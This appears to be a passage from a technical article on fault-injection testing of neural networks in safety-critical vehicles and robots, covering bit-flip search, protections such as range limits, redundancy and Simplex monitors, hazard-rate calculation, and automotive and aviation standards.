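|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating, no fault | 0% | 0% |
| Learning by Cheating, 1,000 random weights | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Learning by Cheating, top 500 | 12% | 12% |
| Learning by Cheating, top 50 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenPilot, no fault | 0% | 0% |
| OpenPilot, 1,000 random weights | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| OpenPilot, top 500 | 10.8% | 0.3% |
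| OpenPilot, top 50 | 22.7% | 0.5% |

For Learning by Cheating, these shares correspond to about 59 accidents per 1,000 runs with randomly chosen weights, 60 per 500 with the top 500, and 7 per 50 with the top 50. Every hazard in these runs ended in an accident. Few hazards did in OpenPilot, partly because it hands control to the driver when it detects a problem.

The figures for the top 50 are less certain than they appear. A single accident in 50 runs would be 2%, so OpenPilot's accident share of 0.5% cannot come from only 50 runs. The team must have tested each weight several times, and repeated runs of the same weight are not independent. If the runs behind the 14% for Learning by Cheating carry about as much information as 50 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 26%. The results are good evidence that high-scoring weights are more dangerous than random ones, but not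 that the top 50 are more dangerous than the top 500.

The search made hazards almost nine times as frequent in OpenPilot but only a little more than twice as frequent in Learning by Cheating. One possible reason is that the team ranked the weights but chose the bits at random. Two bits chosen at random from 32 include the top exponent bit 6.25% of the time. This is close to the 5.9% of random faults that caused accidents in Learning by Cheating, as one would expect if nearly all flips of that bit caused accidents and few others did. The team's comparison of bit positions is also consistent with this explanation, since single flips in the exponent caused more hazards than two or three flips at random positions.

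The score can also miss dangerous bit flips in small weights, because it estimates the effect of deleting a weight, and deleting a small weight is a small change. A weight of 0.001 tends to receive a low score, but a flip in its top exponent bit turns it into about 3 × 10^35. A search for dangerous bit flips should consider how much each flip would change the weight, as TreeFI does. But gradients are reliable only for small changes, so the selected faults still need a full test.

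Schmedding and colleagues used the same map, starting position, random seed and weather for every fault in the main comparison, so the comparison between weights is fair. But their stated margin of three points for the 1,000 random faults applies only to that curved road in cloudy weather. If ρ were 0.1, 1,000 injections in a single scenario would provide about as much evidence about driving in general as ten independent ones. The search may also have missed weights that matter only in other situations. Learning by Cheating has separate final layers for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane, and a fault in one of them has no effect until the car uses that layer.

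### Turning a search result into a rate

A search doesn't measure the failure rate because the tester deliberately picks faults that are more likely to cause accidents. The top 500 weights of Learning by Cheating are 0.002% of the total, so even if every fault in them caused an accident, they would add only 0.002 percentage points to the share of random faults that cause accidents. The best estimate of that share is still the 5.9% from the random sample.

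When the tester knows the probability with which each fault was chosen, importance weights can correct the odds:

estimated failure share = (1/n) × sum of (u/q) over all runs that failed

Here u is the probability of the fault under the fault model (one in a million if there are a million equally likely faults), and q is the tester's probability of choosing it. A fault that the tester made 50 times as likely therefore counts one fiftieth as much.

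Suppose gradients identify 10,000 of a million possible faults as suspicious. The tester draws 500 faults from this group and 500 from the other 990,000:

| Group | Injections | Failures | u/q | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 500 | 200 | 0.02 | 4.00 |
| Other | 500 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The estimate is 5.98 / 1,000, or 0.6%, although 20% of the runs failed. A third of the estimate comes from the single failure in the large group. A second failure there would raise it to 0.8%, while another failure in the suspicious group would barely change it. The search improved the estimate for the suspicious faults, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from faults the tester considered harmless.

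The correction fails for faults the tester could never have chosen, because their q is zero. DriveFI injects only the faults it selects, so its 460 dangerous cases show that at least 0.16% of the candidates were dangerous but set no upper limit on that share. The 41 fault types also have no real-world frequencies attached, so even a complete count would not give the probability that a particle causes a hazard. ISimDL could support a correction because it draws faults with known probabilities, but Colucci and colleagues report its precision, not a corrected failure share.

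ISimDL also lets testers mix in some uniformly random faults, which solves part of this problem. If one injection in five is drawn uniformly from all possible faults, every fault has at least a fifth of the chance of selection it would have under purely uniform sampling. No failure then has a weight above five, so a single unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate. The team can also estimate the failure rate from the uniform injections alone and use it to check the weighted estimate.

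## Testing the protections around the network

Engineers can usually state in a sentence what a protection around a neural network should do, even though the network itself has no complete specification. Fault injection can test that statement directly, and a single counterexample refutes it. Injection therefore gives clearer evidence about the protection than about the network. Some of that evidence remains valid after the network is retrained, because a voter or an error-correcting memory works the same way whatever the weights are.

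| Protection | What it should do | Faults to inject |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Restore a word with one flipped bit and report a word with two | One, two and three flips in the same word |
| Limits on values | Replace every value outside its limits | Errors far outside, just outside and within the limits |
| Repeated calculation | Detect or outvote a wrong copy | An error in one copy, then the same error in two |
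| Monitor with a simple controller | Take over while the machine can still recover | The worst possible command, close to the point of no return |

### What to measure

The most important figure is recall, the share of harmful faults that the protection catches. Testers identify the harmful faults by running the same faults with the protection switched off. Including masked faults would make the figure meaningless, because a protection that reacts to 1% of all faults may be catching every harmful one or none.

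Testers count false alarms in fault-free runs. Even a low rate matters because real faults are rare. In the network described earlier, with 25 million 8-bit weights, a particle would flip a bit about once in 250,000 hours. If there were one false alarm per 1,000 hours, there would be 250 for every flip.

The protection also has to work in time:

time to detect + time to recover < time until harm

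For silent errors, *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* suggests regularly giving the network a reference image with a known output and reloading the model if the output has changed. Reloading restored normal accuracy in every case the study observed. But if the check runs once a second, a car at 72 km/h can travel 20 metres before the reload begins. The check also misses any corruption that doesn't change the output for the reference image.

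### Error-correcting memory

A common scheme stores eight check bits with every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each single flip affects a different combination of groups, so the hardware can locate the flipped bit and restore it. The hardware can detect two flips but not correct them, and it may treat three flips as one and change a bit that was correct.

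Testers can try every single and double bit flip in a given 72-bit word, because there are only 72 single flips and 2,556 pairs. Many systems reread and correct their memory at regular intervals, to repair one flip before another occurs in the same word. Testers should check that this happens soon enough by injecting a second flip some time after the first.

This protection covers only stored data. If the processor calculates a wrong activation, the memory stores the wrong number with matching check bits and later returns it as correct.

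### Limits on values

A range check on activations can catch errors from both memory and arithmetic. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), which introduced the Ranger method, describes two ways to set the limits. Some activation functions have built-in limits, such as −1 and 1 for tanh. ReLU has no upper limit, so engineers run the network on normal data and record how large its activations become.

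*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) tests such limits on three image classifiers. The team derived the limits from about 143,000 training images. Then, for each test image, they flipped one random bit in a 32-bit weight or activation. They counted a fault as harmful if it made a correct classification wrong. The figures below exclude runs that produced infinity or NaN, which the team counted separately.

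| Network and place of the flip | Harmful faults caught | Alarms caused by a harmful fault |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weights | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50, activations | 100% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16, weights | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, activations | 100% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet, weights | 98.9% | 100% |
| AlexNet, activations | 99.4% | 91.3% |

When a value exceeds the limit, Ranger replaces it with the limit, while a method called Clipper replaces it with zero. Clipper worked better for bit flips in the weights and reduced the share of wrong classifications more than 50-fold, to about 1% or less. In a test with traffic-camera images, the most common dangerous mistake after a weight fault was labeling a pedestrian as a car, and Clipper prevented over 99% of these mistakes.

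The high recall depends on the number format. Over 99% of the harmful weight flips were in the top exponent bit, and flipping that bit produces numbers so large that any limit will catch them. As in the engine controller, a wrong value within the limits is not detected. In ResNet-50, the upper limit was as high as 45 in some layers, so an error that turns an activation of 2 into 40 could go undetected. In an 8-bit network, a flipped weight is always a valid 8-bit number, so a check on the format's range cannot detect it. About half the corrupted values in the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues were zeros, which pass almost any range check. Testers should therefore report recall separately for each type of error.

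The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Geissler and colleagues found no activation outside the limits in fault-free runs, but their main test set had only 1,000 images. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% of images, or about 108 alarms an hour for a camera that takes ten images a second. That would hardly matter if the protection only trimmed slightly unusual activations, but it would be unacceptable if each alarm stopped the car.

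Engineers can limit weights as well. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, trained networks that apply a function such as tanh to each weight after reading it from memory. If a bit flip turns a stored 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, tanh returns 1. With this protection, a 32-bit ResNet18 lost little accuracy at a bit error rate of 10^−5, while the unprotected network was no more accurate than random guessing.

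### Anomaly detection at reduced voltage

*CREATE*, the study of the Minecraft agent, tested a range check built into the chip. Xie and colleagues wanted to save energy by running the chip below its normal supply voltage of 0.9 volts. The lower voltage causes timing errors like those from a voltage droop, but they recur throughout a run. They affect the top bits most often, because carries in an addition reach those bits last.

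The chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the products in 24-bit totals. It later converts each total back to 8 bits, and this conversion determines the range that correct totals should stay within. A small circuit at the bottom of each column of the systolic array replaces any total outside this range with zero. Zero is usually a better guess than the corrupted total, because most correct totals are close to zero. The circuits add only 0.08% to the chip's area and 0.10% to its power consumption.

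In the main tests, which used random bit flips, the team repeated each condition at least 100 times. At a bit error rate of 10^−5 in the planner, the unprotected agent never made a wooden or a stone pickaxe. With anomaly detection, it made the wooden pickaxe in 85% of runs and the stone one in 83%. The paper states a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 5% for 100 runs, but at a success rate of 85% the margin is about seven points either way. The improvement from 0% is far too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between the tasks is within the margin of error.

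Errors within the range remained a problem. A few of the planner's activations are much larger than the rest, so the limits have to be wide. Xie and colleagues reduced these outliers with a method they call weight rotation, which multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix before operation. For example, such a matrix turns the activations 10, 0, 0 and 0 into 5, 5, 5 and 5, so the limit can be half as high. The next layer's weights reverse the change. With both measures, the agent still made a stone pickaxe in 85.6% of runs at a bit error rate of 10^−2, compared with about 91% at much lower rates.

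The team also simulated the error pattern for a 0.75-volt supply on eight tasks. Without protection, almost every run failed. Detection alone restored an average of 71% of the error-free success rate, and adding weight rotation restored 97%.

These success rates show that the protections help the agent, but each rate combines the effects of missed errors, false alarms and the agent's own tolerance of errors. The study also assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so its results don't cover flips in stored weights. Xie and colleagues found that calculating everything twice was reliable but used too much energy, partly because the chip had to recover from errors so often. With particle strikes, recovery would be so rare that only the energy used by the second calculation would matter.

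### Repeating or checking the calculation

Comparing two runs of the same calculation can reveal wrong values that pass a range check. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes a satellite accelerator whose two halves can perform the same calculation. One half runs slightly later than the other, so a single disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. If the results differ, the hardware starts a recovery. The control logic is small but critical, so the chip contains three copies of it.

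In a gate-level simulation with injected faults, the duplicated mode had 96% fewer faulty executions than the unprotected design, but it reduced throughput by 48%. For less critical work, the two halves can process different data, which cuts the loss to 5%. Testers should trace the faulty executions that remain in the duplicated mode, because they may share a cause that duplication cannot protect against.

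A checksum is cheaper than a full second calculation. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by two rows of weights:

1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17

3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

The sums of the two weight columns are 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, which equals 17 + 39. If a fault changes 39 to 47, the results add up to 64 instead, so the check detects the error even though 47 may be a normal value. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so engineers have to allow a small difference, and the check misses errors smaller than that.

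Engineers can also triplicate only the most important weights. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, calculated how much each weight contributes to the output, stored the top 1% three times and used a majority vote. They report that AlexNet lost at most 2% accuracy on handwritten digits, but that its accuracy fell below 30% when they instead protected the 1% of weights with the largest values. They put the extra memory at 1%, compared with 200% for triplicating every weight, though two extra copies of 1% of the weights would take 2%.

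The test is weaker than these results make it appear. The printed algorithm flips bits only in the weights that the method protects. At a bit error rate of 10^−4, random flips across the 242-megabyte network would hit about 194,000 bits, 99% of them in unprotected weights. The algorithm also always flips bit 29, the second-highest exponent bit, which brings a typical weight close to zero rather than making it huge. If the team used the same target weights to compare all the methods, its own method was bound to win. A fair test would flip bits at random across all weights, all copies and all bit positions.

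A fixed selection of weights may also not suit every input. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* that the vulnerable parts of a network change with the input. They trained a small additional network to predict these parts during operation, which cut the computing overhead of protection by an average of 42% without reducing accuracy.

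### Identical copies and identical mistakes

If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, three identical copies will all make the same mistake, and a majority vote will not correct it. If the network is wrong on 3% of inputs without any fault, the vote is also wrong on 3%. Three networks with the same error rate but independent errors would produce a wrong majority on about 0.3% of inputs. Separately trained networks usually fall between these figures, because the same inputs tend to be difficult for all of them.

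Conventional systems have a similar problem. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern about common-cause failures in digital nuclear control systems is software faults present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) describes the example of the Boeing 777, whose computing channels use different processors and compilers. Bit-flip tests cannot measure vulnerability to shared faults, because they disturb one copy and leave the others correct. Testers have to run the whole voting system on difficult inputs, without injecting faults, and count how often the majority is wrong.

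### Handing over to a simple controller

Another kind of backup avoids the shared mistake by not using a network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the machine and a decision module switches to a simpler, high-assurance controller when it detects an unsafe action. The simpler controller does not have to do the same job, so in a delivery robot, for example, it might only stop the robot.

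*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) works out how early the handover has to happen if the computer may have to restart completely while the machine is moving. The design allows an unverified main controller, such as a neural network, and requires verification only for a base controller, the decision module and a small program that sends the commands.

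The computer works in cycles of 50 milliseconds. If a fault stops the base controller or the decision module, a watchdog timer restarts the computer from read-only storage, which takes up to 250 milliseconds. The actuators hold their last command during that time. The decision module therefore accepts a command from the main controller only if it predicts that

1. after 50 milliseconds, the machine will be in a state from which the base controller can keep it safe;
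2. after 300 milliseconds, it will also be in such a state, in case the computer has to restart;
3. during the whole 300 milliseconds, it will stay within its safety limits.

Otherwise, the module sends the base controller's command.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². If it brakes immediately, it stops within 1 metre. But if the computer restarts just after commanding an acceleration of 1 m/s², and the restart takes 0.3 seconds, the robot keeps accelerating for that time, travelling 0.65 metres and reaching 2.3 m/s. It then needs another 1.32 metres to stop, so the decision module has to reject the command when the wall is less than 1.97 metres away. With a restart time of two seconds, that distance would be 10 metres. A longer restart leaves fewer states in which the main controller may act, and for some machines there may be none.

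The team tested the design on a simulated inverted pendulum and a real laboratory model of a helicopter. It injected seven kinds of fault:

| Injected fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Main controller gives no output, demands maximum voltage or gradually gets worse | Base controller takes over when necessary |
| A task uses too much processor time or blocks a shared connection | Restart |
| The operating system freezes or the computer reboots | Restart |

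Both machines stayed within their safety limits in these tests. The paper lists results by type of fault but gives no failure rate. The pendulum's main controller was a one-line formula rather than a neural network. This matters little for safety, because the decision module checks every command, whatever its source. But a network might trigger far more takeovers, so testing its usefulness would require the real network.

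The guarantee also depends on the decision module's model of the machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested a monitor for a mobile robot by fault injection. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the monitor's equations. A more realistic simulator included effects missing from those equations, and the monitor needed a longer prediction horizon there. Trials with the real robot confirmed that this longer horizon was about right.

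Testers should therefore inject the worst command when the machine is close to the point of no return, and repeat this with different loads and road surfaces. They should also disturb the monitor's own inputs. If the monitor uses the same frozen camera image as the network, it may calculate that the wall is 3 metres away when it is only 1.5 metres away.

These protections also need separate tests for false alarms. *AgriSense* (2026), a study of a robot that treats plants in a virtual greenhouse, reports that its command guard stopped all 90 injected faults and that the robot reached a safe state within 0.864 seconds. A separate check on the network's inputs rejected all 52 faulty sets of data and accepted the only valid one. The study acknowledges that one accepted case cannot show how often the check would block valid data. The tests also did not show that the robot could brake from full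 speed or resume work afterwards.

### Faults in the protection itself

A particle can also hit the stored numbers and circuits that make up a protection. If the upper limit for a layer's activations is 20, a flip in its top exponent bit reduces it almost to zero. Clipper then sets nearly every positive activation in the layer to zero, a failure that an unprotected network would not have had.

The restart design has the same weakness in its trusted parts. A flip that changes the network's output produces an unverified command, which the decision module can reject. But Jagtap and colleagues assume reliable hardware and exclude faults that alter the logic or output of the base controller or the decision module. They suggest restricting other programs' access to these parts, but this would not prevent a particle from flipping a bit in them. A test campaign for such a system should also inject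 faults into the decision module's memory and registers, and separately count the flips that make the module accept a dangerous command.

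## Turning the results into a safety claim

Fault injection measures the share of bit flips that lead to a hazard, meaning a situation in which the machine could hurt someone. A safety claim needs the number of hazards per hour of operation. Testers can calculate this rate from the share, but only with figures that the injection campaign does not supply.

### From a share to an hourly rate

With the size of the memory included, the conversion introduced at the beginning becomes

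hazard rate = flip rate per megabit × megabits of exposed memory × share of flips that cause a hazard

The network with 25 million 8-bit weights described earlier occupies 200 megabits. Assume that its memory has no error-correcting codes and suffers 100 FIT of bit flips per megabit, and that 0.05% of the flips cause a hazard. Then

100 × 200 = 20,000 FIT of bit flips

20,000 × 0.0005 = 10 FIT of hazards

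This is one flip every 50,000 hours and one hazard every 100 million hours (10 FIT). The hazard rate is only as accurate as the assumed flip rate. It would be 2 FIT if the flip rate were 20 FIT per megabit, and 1,000 FIT at an altitude where flips are 100 times as frequent.

By the rule of three, a team that has observed no hazards needs about 6,000 independent injections to support the 0.05% figure. If one injection causes a hazard, the team needs about 9,500. It should plan for the larger number, because even if the true share of injections that cause a hazard is 0.01%, a fifth of the required limit, 45% of campaigns with 6,000 injections would produce at least one hazard.

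Without fault injection, getting the same evidence would take 300 million hours of driving without a hazard, because each of the 6,000 flips would take 50,000 hours to occur. Fault injection causes each flip on purpose, so 6,000 runs take 100 hours if each lasts a minute.

If the same car also causes a hazard once in 100,000 hours with no fault present, because the network misjudges a scene, the rate from these mistakes is 10,000 FIT, a thousand times the rate from bit flips. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year, bit flips would cause one hazard every two and a half years. The network's ordinary mistakes would cause 400 a year, and the injection campaign does nothing to reduce them.

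### Matching the share to the flip rate

The share and the flip rate have to refer to the same fault. Schmedding and colleagues tested the driving agent Learning by Cheating and found that 5.9% of random faults caused an accident, but each of those faults was a double flip in one weight, which is much rarer than a single flip. The agent's network occupies 681 megabits, which would mean about 68,000 FIT of flips at the rate assumed above. Multiplying this by 5.9% would give about 4,000 FIT, which is far too high. The calculation needs the rate of double flips, and it should also account for what the computer does when error-correcting memory reports one.

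The share also has to cover the whole time the error remains in memory. Suppose the testers observe the car for one minute after each injection and find a share of 0.05%. In normal use, the computer reloads the weights only when the car starts, and a flip typically remains for another half hour. The testers cannot tell from one-minute runs how much that extra time raises the share. If the dangerous flips cause trouble immediately wherever the car is, the share remains 0.05%. If each further minute brings a new situation with another 0.05% chance of a hazard, the share rises to about 1.5% and the hazard rate to 300 FIT.

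Bit flips can also occur outside the weights, in activations, the processor's registers and its control logic. Each of these locations has its own flip rate and its own share of flips that lead to harmful outcomes. To find the total rate of harmful outcomes, engineers have to multiply the rate by the share for each location, including the weights, and add the results.

### Car standards

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different risks of a learned component in a car. The first, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. It sorts hazards into levels from ASIL A to ASIL D by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver could control it. For ASIL D, the most demanding level, the usual target is a random hardware failure rate below 10 FIT. The standard also recommends fault injection, most strongly at the higher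 levels, to check that protections react as specified.

The 10 FIT limit covers everything that can violate the same safety goal. According to Automotive IQ's *ISO 26262*, the metric adds up unprotected faults, faults that a protection misses, and combinations of several faults. If a network's weights alone cause 10 FIT of hazards, no allowance is left for the processor, the sensors or permanent faults.

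The network's ordinary mistakes do not count towards this target. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018), the hardware part of the standard, excludes "the nominal performance" of electronic systems. The car in the example could meet the 10 FIT target and still cause 400 hazards a year across the fleet.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers those mistakes. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which include a specification that overlooks a situation and a component that performs too poorly. It applies to systems that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, and it excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. It sets no universal limit comparable to the 10 FIT, so manufacturers have to justify their own.

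The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both kinds of error. It addresses insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, and supplements the other two standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a network that estimates a battery's charge, assigns the trained model to ISO/PAS 8800 but keeps a conventional program that prepares the model's input under ISO 26262, even if that program is part of the AI system.

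ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions and call on the driver when necessary. If so, a tester may have a precise fault-free error rate but no agreed limit to compare it with.

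All three documents are being revised. The twelve-week ballot on the third edition of ISO 26262's hardware part starts on 14 October 2026. The draft's catalogue entry, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), repeats the exclusion of nominal performance. But it also still refers to the 2018 editions of other parts, so that exclusion may be left over from the old entry. A study of a working draft for the next ISO 21448 began in July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026).

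ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for the first two parts of a full ISO 8800 standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to contain general requirements for all kinds of AI, and later parts are to add details for machine learning. A separate project on measuring AI safety in road vehicles began in June, but testers do not yet have a finished ISO document on the subject.

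### Aviation guidance

Aviation has no finished standard for machine learning in aircraft equipment. Conventional certification traces each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but a requirement cannot be traced to a single weight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing additional guidance. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and data control among the evidence it expects, along with a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

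EASA has proposed two changes to its guidance in the past year, and neither is final. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The second issue, from 2024, covered systems that assist or cooperate with people. The third adds reinforcement learning and highly automated systems that operate with no person present.

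The industry's own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026. A supplement on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

### The case for injection as evidence

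Engineers disagree about how much weight to give an injection campaign when the component is a neural network. Supporters argue first that bit flips are a real source of hazards and that physicists can measure their rate. Schmedding and colleagues also write that transient faults have already contributed to car crashes, citing a press article about a lawsuit against Toyota. Experts in that case showed that a flipped bit could make a driver lose control of the engine speed, which does not prove that one did. The argument from measured flip rates is stronger because it doesn't depend on any particular accident.

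The second argument is that injection finds weaknesses in a design, and engineers can fix these without knowing how often the fault occurs. Schmedding and colleagues added Ranger, the limit on activations described earlier, to Learning by Cheating. They then compared four corrupted versions of the network, each with a fault in a different layer, with and without this protection:

| Layer with the fault | Runs with an accident, without Ranger | Runs with an accident, with Ranger |
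|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

Ranger worked in the middle of the network but failed at the end, where a limited value goes almost directly into the points the car is supposed to follow and the limit can be far from the correct value. In another test, a fault in the part of the network for left turns moved only one of the five points, and the car turned too wide and hit a wall. Testing four corrupted networks doesn't show how often such faults occur, but it is enough to show that the output needs its own check.

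### Averages and rare dangerous cases

Critics object that an average can hide the cases that matter. Nascimento and colleagues argue that the usual measures for AI components in general reflect overall performance and mask specific failures and their consequences.

When OpenPilot, the driver-assistance system, was tested with faults in random weights, its planning software issued an alert in 19.8% of runs that it could not find a feasible path, and returned control to the driver. With faults in the 50 weights that the gradient search ranked highest, it did so in only 4.0% of runs, although hazards were almost nine times as frequent. A team that tested only with random faults would have overestimated the safety checks. The size of the drop in alerts is uncertain, because the paper's total for driver interventions falls only from 21.4% to 18.3% and does not match its count of alerts.

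Supporters can reply that an hourly rate already includes rare faults in proportion to how often they occur. At 100 FIT per megabit, the 50 weights would add at most 0.16 FIT.

This reply works for places in memory, because particles hit them at random, but not for traffic situations. Suppose 5% of flips cause a hazard while the car is overtaking and none do otherwise, and overtaking takes up 1% of driving time. If each error is brief, the average share of flips that cause a hazard is 0.05%, and the hazard rate is 10 FIT, as before. But the rate during overtaking is 1,000 FIT, and a campaign without overtaking would have found no hazards. Testers can answer the objection by reporting a separate rate for each type of situation, provided their scenarios include the dangerous ones.

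### Results after retraining

The second objection is that retraining makes the results obsolete, because it can change the effect of every flip. This is because, according to EASA, a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. However, some of the test report is still useful after retraining.

| Result | After retraining on the same hardware |
|---|---|
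| Flip rate of the memory | Still valid |
| Tests of error-correcting memory, voting and restarts | Still valid if these parts are unchanged |
| Limits on activations | Engineers have to derive new limits and test them |
| Share of flips that cause a hazard | Testers have to measure it again |
| List of the most dangerous weights | Testers have to calculate it again |
| Fault-free hazard rate | Testers have to measure it again |

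Supporters reply that a computer can repeat the campaign automatically with the same scenarios. On a single test bench where a run takes ten minutes, 6,000 runs take about 42 days, which is too long for a network that gets monthly updates. Ten benches running in parallel take a little over four days.

A shorter repeat supports a much weaker claim. After 600 injections without a hazard, the upper limit for the share is 0.5%, or 100 FIT in the example. The team could combine these runs with the old 6,000 only by assuming that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is what the repeat is meant to test. A short campaign can still catch a large deterioration. If the share has risen to 1%, 600 injections will almost certainly include a hazard.

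According to its published table of contents, ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate section on retraining, revalidation and reapproval. The draft of another part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), covers change management and "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a product's record in operation. A network that changes every month has little time to build such a record.

Engineers can also base the claim on a protection that does not depend on the weights. If a decision module like the one in the Simplex architecture checks every command, the team can assume that, at worst, every flip makes the network produce a dangerous command. The module then has to stop 99.95% of these commands to reduce 20,000 FIT to 10. Showing this also takes about 6,000 independent tests with dangerous commands, without a miss. But the team doesn't have to repeat the tests after retraining,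 as long as they cover the commands that any version of the network could give.

Such a module may also stop dangerous commands caused by the network's ordinary mistakes. If it did this equally well, it would reduce the 10,000 FIT in the example to 5, but it would need its own information about the surroundings to do so.

### Whether the main risk lies elsewhere

The third objection is that other weaknesses of learned components may deserve priority over bit flips. In *SoK*, a review of faults and attacks in computer-controlled machines, Bulusu (2025) notes that learned components lack the stability of traditional controllers and react strongly when conditions differ from the training data. In the worked example, reducing the network's ordinary mistakes by 1% would prevent 100 FIT of hazards, ten times as much as eliminating all bit flips.

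Supporters reply that this ratio varies between systems. A robot policy with seven billion 16-bit parameters occupies 112,000 megabits. At 100 FIT per megabit, its memory would suffer a flip about every 89 hours, and if 0.05% of these caused a hazard, the rate would be 5,600 FIT, more than half the assumed rate of ordinary mistakes. Error-correcting memory would remove most of this, but that would need to be tested. The ratio also changes as networks improve. If better training reduced the ordinary hazard rate from 10,000 FIT to 100, the same 10 FIT from bit flips would make up 9% of the total.

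Supporters also point out that injection can simulate more than bit flips. Nascimento and colleagues cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who recommends it for testing AI-based systems under rare or unexpected conditions. Their own study injected missed vehicles, which concern the larger risk directly. They also stress that injected faults must resemble what happens in the real system.

For a network of the size in the example, the critics are right that most of the effort should go to risks other than hardware failures. The injection campaign is still required, because ISO 26262 sets its target for hardware failures regardless of how large the other risks are. A good result for one kind of risk also cannot make up for missing evidence on the other.

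### Questions for a test report

A defensible claim includes the conditions under which it holds, so that a reviewer can check each one. For the example, the claim might read: "With version 4.2 of the network in 8-bit form, single bit flips in the weights cause hazards at a rate below 10 FIT, at 95% confidence. This applies to dry motorways, assumes a bit-flip rate of 100 FIT per megabit, and includes errors that remain until the next start."

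*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Assurance 2.0 as an approach that requires developers to deal openly with "defeaters", or reasons why a safety argument might be wrong. The following questions check for the most likely defeaters in an injection report.

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Which network, number format and hardware did the team test? | Engineers have retrained or converted the network since then and call the change minor. |
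| Which faults did the team inject, and where does their rate come from? | The report mentions only "random bit flips", or multiplies the share for one kind of fault by the rate of another. |
| How did the team choose the faults? | It searched for dangerous faults and then divided failures by injections as though it had drawn them at random. |
| How many independent scenarios were there? | The margin of error treats 10,000 runs in 20 scenarios as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence. |
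| Which situations do the scenarios leave out? | The report gives one average and no results for difficult manoeuvres. |
| What counted as a failure, and when did the team decide this? | Changed classifications stand in for hazards, or the team set the limits after seeing the results. |
| How often did the system fail without a fault? | The figure is missing, or the team removed the scenarios in which the reference run failed. |
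| How long did each error stay in place? | The runs end after a minute, but the machine operates for hours without reloading its weights. |
| What does "no failures" mean in numbers? | The report gives a failure rate of zero with no upper limit. |
| What did the protections miss? | The report gives only the success rate with protections switched on, and no count of false alarms. |
| Which parts of the computer does the hourly rate include? | The team compares the rate for weights alone with the full 10 FIT. |
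| What supports the simulation? | Every result comes from one simulator, with no beam test or physical trial to check it. |
| Which tests will the team repeat after the next update? | It has no plan, or it intends to repeat only the fault-free tests. |
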